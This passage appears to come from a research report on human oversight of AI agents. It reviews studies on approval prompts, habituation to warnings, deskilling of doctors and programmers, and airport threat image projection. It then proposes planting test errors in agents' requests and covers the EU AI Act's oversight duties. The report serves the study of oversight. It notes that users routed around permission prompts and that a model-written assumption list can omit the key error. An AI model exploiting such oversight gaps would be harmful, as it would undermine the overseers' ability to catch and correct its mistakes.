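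Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. They rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, though the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. Their ratings of their own critical thinking did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the one that only clicked a button. The assumptions question seemed to require little extra effort. Participants found it less mentally demanding than the two questions together, and overall workload was about the same in every group.

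Ghosh and colleagues think the assumptions question did better than the what-if question because a plan's steps already contain its assumptions, whereas answering "what if" means imagining how a change would affect everything that follows. A simpler possibility is that the assumptions question helped by giving participants new information about the plan, since it included a list of possible assumptions that GPT-4o had written for each step. The what-if question came from a template and added no information. People in the Magentic-UI studies also valued a list of the agent's assumptions, without having to answer a question about it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show everyone the list and ask only some of them the question.

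In separate interviews, 12 people tried the control and each of the two questions. Six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. One interviewee had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it, but after seeing the assumptions question, went back to a step where the AI had relied on information that was not in the source document. Both questions often led people to reread the source. However, the interviewees did the same two tasks under every condition, so they knew the material better each time.

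### How quickly people stop noticing a warning

The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour, so neither shows whether a question still works after a month of daily use. The best evidence on this comes from research on security warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) studied habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring.

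In the first experiment, 15 people spent half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days. Each day they saw 40 computer warnings four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half were "polymorphic", meaning their appearance changed, for example with a red background, an added symbol or a jiggling motion. Brain activity and eye movements both showed that attention fell within each session and across the week, but more slowly for the changing warnings. Attention only partly recovered overnight.

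Habituation can begin almost immediately. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, report that warnings that change in appearance kept their advantage throughout a five-day experiment.

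People can look at a warning without obeying it, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Every weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store on their own phones. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and all the students had passed a quiz on these rules.

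At the start, students in both groups rejected 87 percent of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who saw a fixed design rejected 55 percent, and those who saw changing designs rejected 76 percent. The researchers assigned the designs at random, so the difference is good evidence that variation reduced the decline.

Their statistical model gives a rate of decline. If *n* is the number of warnings a person has already seen, the odds of rejecting a forbidden app are proportional to

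*e*^(−0.027*n*) for a fixed warning, and

*e*^(−0.012*n*) for a changing one.

The odds halve after about 26 fixed warnings or 58 changing ones. The students saw fewer than five a day, so 26 warnings took them just over a working week. Someone using a coding agent in Manual mode could see that many prompts in a morning. The rates may not apply to agents, but a design that works for a student who sees five warnings a day could stop working much sooner for a programmer who sees fifty prompts a day.

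Habituation may not explain all of the decline. The apps were safe, and students who had installed several forbidden ones without visible harm may have decided that the warnings didn't matter. By contrast, Ancker and colleagues found no decline over months in how often clinicians accepted six new reminders. Perhaps people keep responding to messages as long as they find them useful and not just a hindrance.

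The students also had an easier job than most overseers, because they only had to spot one of four phrases they already knew. Variation can get someone to look at a command again, but it can't help them understand it, so a new background colour would probably have prevented few of the mistakes Anthropic's testers made early in their sessions.

### Where to add friction, and how much

The meal experiment suggests that developers should reserve friction for decisions where a mistake would do a lot of harm. Suppose an agent is wrong in 1 percent of its requests, and forcing functions have the same effects as they had on the choice of ingredient. In 10,000 requests, the overseer would correctly reject 19 more bad ones but wrongly reject about 495 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a bad request does at least 26 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Wrongly letting an agent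 delete a customer database easily does that much harm, but wrongly accepting a small edit that the user can undo does not.

For a long task, it makes sense to ask the overseer about the plan, because a wrong assumption is easiest to correct before the agent acts on it. The question should be specific. For the family's aquarium trip, "The agent assumes a child's ticket costs $25. Is that right?" gives the person something to look up, whereas it is easy to click yes to "Have you checked this plan?" without checking. The main weakness is that a model writes the list of assumptions and can leave out the one that matters. A second question would take more effort to answer, and Ghosh and colleagues' results don't suggest it would catch more errors.

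Each interruption takes time and may also make the next one less effective. A 30-second wait on each of 100 requests a day adds up to 50 minutes, but a wait on only the five riskiest adds up to two and a half. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where a model predicts they will help, based partly on the AI's own uncertainty. This filter would miss an agent that is confidently wrong, so the developer should also ask questions when an action could do serious damage, and ask a few at random. The developer can also vary how the questions look, which takes little work.

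User satisfaction matters mainly because people might find a way around a question they find tiresome, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts. But developers shouldn't choose a design by its satisfaction ratings, because in both experiments the ratings poorly predicted which errors people caught. Developers could run a better test by showing the question to a random half of users for a month and planting errors in the first and last weeks. They would record how many errors each group caught, how long each group took and how many users switched the question off.

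## Doctors, pilots and programmers who lose practice

A well-timed question helps only if the overseer knows enough to answer it. Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose this knowledge once a machine did their work, and some researchers think AI is now causing the same loss among professionals. Their best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It is a standard measure of performance because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

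In late 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months or so before it arrived and the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

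| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the software caused the whole fall, the doctors missed an adenoma in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier.

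But other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74 percent more than in the first. The endoscopists may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection lasted. The second group of patients also included more men, which Budzyń and colleagues point out should have raised the detection rate. But it was slightly younger, which should have lowered the rate, and the adjustment for age only distinguished patients under 60 from older ones.

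The examinations with the software on also suggest that something besides lost skill was involved. In randomised trials, such software raises the detection rate by about eight points on average. Here, the rate with the software on was three points below the old unassisted rate, though chance could explain that gap. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the software should have made up for it. Hurry, a change in patients, or a habit of searching less carefully whether or not the software was running would lower both rates. Budzyń and colleagues favour dependence as the explanation, and suggest that trials may exaggerate the software's benefit because the unassisted doctors in them have come to rely on it.

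The fall was also very uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, a drop that chance could explain. By a rough calculation, the five women account for two-thirds of the missing detections. The centres that started with the highest rates fell furthest, which may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

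Even if the software was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and probably didn't lose the ability to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on. Their explanation sounds more like complacency that carried over into the days without AI, and attention can recover much faster than skill.

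### A contrary result from Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

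| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because they were still learning, which could hide some loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

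The two studies also measured different things. In Poland, the doctors were still using the software on other days, while in Norway they had stopped, and the Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 millimetres. Doctors may therefore miss more small growths while they work alongside AI and recover when it is gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, which would fit a lapse of attention. Chance and the Polish waiting lists could also explain the whole difference. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups.

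Pedersen and colleagues describe a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline in the three years after the software arrived. Doctors also gain experience in three years, which could hide a loss of skill, so this is weak evidence against deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, which also reviews the Norwegian trial, calls the evidence inconsistent, which is fair.

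### Programmers who never learn the skill

The inexperienced Norwegians did much better with the software. Without it, they were no worse than before but not measurably better, after adjustment for differences between their patients. This problem differs from deskilling because someone who learned the job with AI may never have had the skill, whereas a professional who has lost it may recover it with practice.

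In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 52 programmers who did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use a chatbot able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

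The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, although the paper reports a difference of 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. That difference was 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, which was not a significant difference. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the part closest to oversight. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

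How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a great deal:

| Way of using AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
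| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the group without AI. But the participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. To find out whether telling staff to ask more questions would help, researchers would have to assign people to these ways of working at random. The group with the worst result asked the AI to check the code again and again, which looks conscientious. In the experiment with silent defects, programmers who relied on such general checks also missed most of the errors.

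The trial has limits. Participants took the quiz straight after half an hour of tasks, so it didn't test what they would remember a month later. The researchers paid a flat fee and told participants to work as fast as they could, which encourages people to hand the work to the AI. Participants were new to Trio, but more than half had at least seven years' programming experience.

A larger trial in schools had a similar result. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), about a thousand pupils took part, and those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. These two trials are better evidence than the colonoscopy studies because the researchers assigned AI at random. But the participants were learners, so the results may not apply to an experienced accountant who starts using an agent.

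### What the essay-writing study measured

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is often the first study people mention when they say that AI makes us worse at thinking. It is also the brain study that Mitchell and colleagues cite. The researchers used scalp electrodes (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), people using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

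Unsurprisingly, people remember less of an essay they did not fully write. Weaker connectivity is harder to interpret. It may mean that people put in less effort while the tool did part of the work, as they would with a calculator. It doesn't show that they had lost the ability to write without help.

The claim about lasting effects depends on the final session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and still seemed less engaged. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants remained by then, and only some of them were former ChatGPT users. One more essay from so few people cannot show a permanent decline, or even one that lasts another month. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also object to the small sample, the EEG analysis and the inconsistent reporting of results, and doubt that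 others could reproduce the analyses.

Kosmyna and colleagues call their finding "cognitive debt", which suggests a loss that will hurt people later. Their study is a reasonable basis for a larger experiment that tests what people can do without AI before and after months of using it.

### Cancer specialists who felt their judgement fade

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied the gradual loss of skill at work. They followed the first year of an AI system that plans radiation treatment for cancer at a North American hospital group. They interviewed staff, ran workshops and watched people work, with 42 participants in all. Passi also co-wrote the study.

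By the hospital's own measures, the system made planning 15 percent faster and the plans slightly better. But a dosimetrist (a specialist who designs the doses) who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped after one or two. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense immediately when a complex plan was wrong, but now did so less often. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

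The researchers also asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and report that it took longer than it used to. This is weak evidence, because the exercise was informal and there were no times from before the system arrived. The rest of the evidence is what staff said about themselves in interviews, and people are not always good judges of their own skill. Still, the staff noticed themselves checking less while every official figure was improving, a change that a performance dashboard would miss.

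Some participants had already started to protect their skills. One doctor planned at least one case a week without AI. Another did a weekly session of manual work and recorded it as quality assurance, because management would accept that. A physicist had the team predict the AI's output before running it, with a free coffee for whoever came closest. This is a playful way to have people decide before they see the AI's advice, and it takes little effort.

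In the workshops, participants and researchers turned such habits into proposals:

- Monthly drills in which staff plan without AI, using some of the time it saves.
- An alert when somebody approves a borderline plan instantly, followed by a colleague's review without AI.
- A "do-not-automate" list of complex cases that people handle themselves.
- The right to override the AI or switch it off without a penalty.

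Ehsan and colleagues evaluated the proposals with 17 other people, who worked through imagined cases in medicine and software. This can show whether a proposal makes sense to staff, but not whether it preserves their skills. It also won't settle who accepts the lost output when staff spend time on manual practice. One administrator said the board wanted a 20 percent rise in productivity, and each hour of practice makes that harder to reach.

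### Which skills pilots keep

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

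The study included only sixteen pilots and did not follow them over the years, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. If the pattern also holds for people who use AI agents, which part of the job they practise matters. A programmer may remember how to write a loop long after losing track of how the whole system fits together. The bookkeeper with the invoice agent needs practice at working out why two totals disagree more than at typing in invoices.

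In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for instance when the workload is low. Quiet flights are a safe time to practise, but they mostly exercise the hand skills that Casner's pilots had kept. To practise for a failed instrument, pilots need a simulator or another setting where an instructor can make things go wrong.

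### Whether practice without AI works

After the Polish study appeared, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) wrote to the journal to recommend "AI-off practice", periods of routine work or simulation without the software. They cite no trial showing that this keeps doctors able to catch the software's errors, and Ehsan and colleagues did not run one. The aviation evidence is about flying, not supervising AI. The remedy is plausible, but a deployer who adopts it now is relying on analogy.

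The Polish study hints that unassisted work may not be enough to preserve skills. Because the software was repeatedly switched off during the trial, the endoscopists did 47 percent of their examinations without it, far more practice than most employers would allow. This practice did not prevent the decline if AI caused it, and if something else did, the study gives no reason to think that these doctors needed the practice.

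One possible explanation is that a doctor who misses an adenoma during an ordinary examination usually doesn't find out that day, so months of unassisted work can leave a bad habit uncorrected. The programmers in the silent-defects experiment improved after they saw which errors they had missed. Drills with known answers may therefore be more effective than ordinary work with the AI switched off, though this too needs testing.

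Van de Sande and colleagues also argue that some loss of skill is acceptable. They use the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when a tool reliably does part of a job, so that people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist who leaves some of the searching to software, for example, may take more care to expose every fold of the bowel. This is a good objection to treating every lost skill as a harm, but it depends on the software being reliable and on somebody still being able to tell when it isn't.

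### How a deployer could find out

Van de Sande and colleagues suggest auditing performance with and without AI separately. For an overseer, the audit with AI should count the agent's errors that the person catches, because a good overall result may be entirely the agent's work. The two measurements together say more than either one alone:

| Work without the agent | Agent's errors caught | Likely explanation |
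|---|---|---|
| Worse | Fewer | Lost skill, so try drills |
| Worse | As many as before | Skill reallocation, which may be harmless |
| As good as before | Fewer | Complacency or fatigue, so drills may not help |

To test whether the drills work, a deployer could first measure how many planted errors each person catches, then randomly assign half the staff to practise without the agent one morning a week. After six months, it would test everyone again and compare the two groups. This second test should take place on a different day from the practice, since a change of task can restore attention without improving anyone's skill.

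Suppose the drills raise the hit rate from 50 to 65 percent. The deployer would need about 170 planted errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement. With 20 people per group, that is nine errors per person. The actual number would be somewhat higher because one person's results on different errors are not independent. A large company could manage this, but a clinic with four doctors would have to pool its results with others.

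The deployer should also switch the agent off during the drills, because asking people not to use it may not work. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

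## Planted threats, breaks and rotation in airport baggage screening

Airports have planted errors in their employees' work for decades. A security officer, or screener, looks at X-ray images of bags and decides within seconds whether each can go through. Nearly every bag is harmless, the decisions are repetitive, and passengers are waiting. People who approve an agent's actions all day work in similar conditions. But a screener's mistake could bring down an aircraft, so regulators have long required airports to test screeners on the job and limit their time at the screen.

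### How airports plant a threat

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports do this to between 1 and 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the screener inspects the same bag again without the added picture. If it had not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. The software notifies screeners when they miss a planted threat, and it records every result.

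In the EU, screeners who score below a threshold must take extra training. Some airports also tie rewards or penalties to the score. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

### Why people miss rare threats

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found it in searches for road hazards, cancers and weapons in baggage.

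People could miss rare targets because they get worse at telling threats from harmless objects, or because they demand more evidence before calling something a threat. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test these two explanations. People demanded much more evidence when targets were rare (Hedges' *g* of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The true increase in the evidence they demanded may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest increases.

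An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a screener rates how dangerous each bag looks, and the ratings average 0 for harmless bags and 2 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. A screener who stops every bag rated above 1 catches 84 percent of threats and stops 16 percent of harmless bags. If the screener starts stopping only bags rated above 1.75, those figures fall to 60 and 4 percent. The screener can still tell dangerous bags from harmless ones as well as before and delays far fewer passengers, but misses two and a half times as many threats.

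*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) instead attributes misses to people's minds wandering more often when there is little to find. Both explanations may be partly right, and they favour different remedies. A break should help a screener whose mind is wandering, but it does little to change how often they expect to see a bomb.

People are also more likely to miss the kinds of threat that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players found only 27 percent of those. An overseer who often corrects an agent's formatting may therefore miss a rare request to delete a backup.

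### Whether planted items correct the problem or only measure it

The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven changes to the task, such as slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection improved only when they added bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

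Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that professional screeners also responded to such a burst. Hopkin writes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners did better when banned objects became common in the fourth set of bags, and kept the improvement when the objects became rare again.

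TIP spreads the planted threats out instead of bunching them together. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with students who searched for a letter among similar shapes. Scattering planted targets among the ordinary trials helped the students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. But when they searched for two letters and only one of them was ever planted, they got no better at finding the other.

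In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, one letter made up 80 percent of the planted targets. Detection of that letter on ordinary trials rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent, while detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. In a similar experiment with eye tracking, students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the difference.

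Planting can therefore partly correct the low-prevalence effect, mostly for the kinds of target that people see planted. The benefit may be smaller at an airport than in the laboratory, because the planted letters raised the share of trials with a target from 20 to 40 percent, while TIP raises the share of bags with a threat from almost zero to a few percent. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that had not. In breast screening, though, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

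It is less clear how much feedback to give. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped even without feedback, but they recommend giving it because people otherwise never learn about the targets they missed. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift towards answering "no target". These results are compatible, because someone told "correct, nothing there" a hundred times learns how rare targets are. A developer who plants errors in an agent's requests should reveal each planted error, but not confirm every time that an approved request was harmless.

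### What the results reveal about one person

A score based on only a few planted items is mostly luck. If *H* is a person's true hit rate and *n* the number of planted items, the approximate 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*H* × (1 − *H*) / *n*).

| Planted items | Margin at a true hit rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 percentage points |
| 50 | ±11 percentage points |
| 200 | ±6 percentage points |

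The approximation is crude for ten items, since it includes an impossible hit rate of 105 percent, but it gives the right idea. If an employer sends anyone who catches fewer than eight out of ten for retraining, it will send about a third of the people whose true hit rate is exactly 80 percent.

An employer comparing screeners also needs to know the score's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, checked whether screeners who did well on even days also did well on odd days. For 333 cabin baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. For 74 checked baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

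The cabin screeners' planted threats were so easy to detect that nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so there were few differences to measure. Their software also inserted the threats into bags at random, so one screener might get a gun in an empty bag and another a gun behind a laptop. The checked-baggage software used complete images that experts had prepared in advance. It also included harmless bags, so the airport could measure false alarms.

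That matters because people differ greatly in how readily they object. Individual cabin screeners raised alarms on anywhere from 0 to 19 percent of bags without a planted threat. Some of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items, but a screener who stops more bags will generally catch more planted threats without being any better at recognising them.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 cabin screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They confirmed that reliability rises with the number of planted items as a standard formula predicts:

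*r* / (1 − *r*) is proportional to *n*,

where *r* is the reliability. Averaged over the four years, the airport needed about 125 planted threats per screener for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Testing specialists accept 0.7 for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. The average screener saw 345 planted threats in half a year, enough for the middle standard but not the highest.

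The number required for 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, as average scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the pictures. They recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

They also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught 79 percent of these items. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score, the odds of catching the item were almost 50 percent higher, which would take an average screener from 79 to roughly 85 percent. TIP scores therefore help predict how well screeners detect real items, but screeners caught a larger share of the planted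 threats than of the smuggled items, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that a screener would catch 90 percent of actual weapons.

### Limits on time at the screen

Under EU Regulation 2015/1998, cabin baggage screeners normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes without reviewing any. The limit applies only when the flow of images is uninterrupted. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, screeners moved between four checkpoint positions, usually about every 20 minutes.

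The research gives some support for a time limit, but not for exactly 20 minutes. Attention can fail well before the half-hour that Bainbridge cited. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on security research, notes that performance can decline within five to ten minutes on very demanding tasks. It also mentions a study in which checkpoint screeners' performance declined after ten minutes, but only when their workload was high.

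A later field experiment, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), also found that workload mattered. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport worked at the screen for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. When the load was low or average, screeners detected a steady share of threats over the hour. When it was high, they sped up and missed more threats as time went on. The researchers suggested allowing sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. This suggests that, for someone who approves an agent's requests, the number of requests per hour matters at least as much as session length.

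Rotation gives screeners a change of work rather than a rest. In *Rest Is Best* (2015), William Helton and Paul Russell interrupted people during a long monitoring task and found that complete rest restored their performance better than switching to another task. Moving a clerk from approving refunds to approving invoices would probably do less good than a break. A screener who switches from reading X-ray images to searching bags by hand gets a bigger change, but the search still takes attention.

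Having people do the automated task themselves for a while may also help. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). In a flight simulation, participants did two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally failed. Partway through the second of three half-hour sessions, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they noticed more of its failures than participants whose automation had run throughout.

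A deployer could copy this by having a clerk, midway through a shift, decide the next ten refunds without the agent. This would be much shorter than the weekly practice proposed to prevent deskilling, and would aim to restore attention. The experiment was a laboratory study of a single period of work, so nobody knows whether the benefit would survive months of routine. A deployer could find out by planting errors before and after the manual spell, and could use the same test to decide when to schedule breaks.

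### Planting errors in an agent's work

Anthropic's swapped-command experiment is the closest published example of threat image projection (TIP) for people who oversee agents, but it used hired testers and tested each of them once. No company appears to have published results from regularly planting errors for the staff who oversee its agents.

In an approval queue, a planted item would be a request that looks like any other but asks for something clearly wrong, like the false refund request at the retailer. The developer must ensure that approving it does nothing, preferably by creating it in the interface without connecting it to the agent's tools. After the clerk decides, the software should reveal the test and, if the planted request replaced a real one, show the real one for a fresh decision, as TIP does with the bag.

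Planting defects in code review is riskier, because a defect could end up in the product. The deployer could put the defect in a copy of the pull request that the system cannot merge, and tell the reviewer about it as soon as they approve or reject the change. Colleagues should not be able to build on the copy. The developer should keep reviewers' responses to planted items out of the agent's training data, or the agent could learn from errors it did not make.

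How often to plant items depends on the volume of work. Suppose a deployer plants errors in 3 percent of items, close to the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. Someone who answers 500 permission prompts a week would see 15 planted ones a week and reach 200 in about three months. Someone who reviews 50 pull requests a week would need more than two and a half years to reach 200. Measuring the team therefore makes more sense for code review, and it is also less intrusive. Twenty such reviewers would together see 200 planted defects in about seven weeks.

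An overseer who misses a planted error should immediately see what was wrong. Rechecking their last few consequential approvals would also be sensible, because they may have missed real errors too. The deployer should not discipline anyone for a single miss. If the whole team's hit rate falls late in the day, the deployer should reduce the queue or add breaks before sending anyone for training.

The message an overseer sees after stopping a command that was not a test also needs careful wording. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the software reveals that it had not planted a threat. An overseer who stops a suspicious command and reads "this was not a test" could make the same mistake and let it run. A better message would be "this request is real and needs investigating".

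### Errors that no library contains

The airport in Buser and colleagues' study used two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, mostly of bombs, with some guns, knives and other items. A gun looks much the same at every airport, and a screener can recognise it without knowing anything about the passenger. An agent's errors are far more varied, and no standard library of them exists. An agent might guess a ticket price, average the wrong measurements, ignore refunds or delete the only copy of a file, and many of these are errors only because of what the user wanted.

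This limits both uses of planted items. A high hit rate on dangerous commands is weak evidence that the overseer would notice a guessed price. If Becker and colleagues' results with letters carry over, planting dangerous commands would not make overseers better at noticing guessed prices. It could also draw their attention to the wrong part of the screen, although the students did not get significantly worse at finding the letter that was never planted.

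A deployer could build its own library from past incidents and from defects that colleagues found late. Software can also generate defects easily by making small changes to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", but these won't cover cases where the code was written to do the wrong thing. Even airports struggle to make planted threats realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of planted images, and about a third looked unrealistic. Agents also change with each new model, so a planted request in last year's style might stand out.

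The equivalent of a covert test would avoid some of these problems. A deployer could run the agent in a sealed-off copy of its systems, give it an outdated price list, and see whether the overseer notices the wrong total. The error would appear in the agent's own words, with whatever explanation the agent gives for it. Someone would have to confirm each time that the agent had made the mistake, so a deployer could run these tests only occasionally, to check whether results from planted items that take less work predict what overseers catch.

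## The EU AI Act's duties for developers and deployers

The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of some AI systems. It does not limit overseers' hours or workload, whereas European aviation rules limit how long airport screeners may look at X-ray images. It also sets no minimum share of problems that overseers must catch. The Act leaves developers (which it calls providers) and deployers to work out how to make oversight effective.

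### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page includes the power to override the system and to stop it safely. In full, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

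- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
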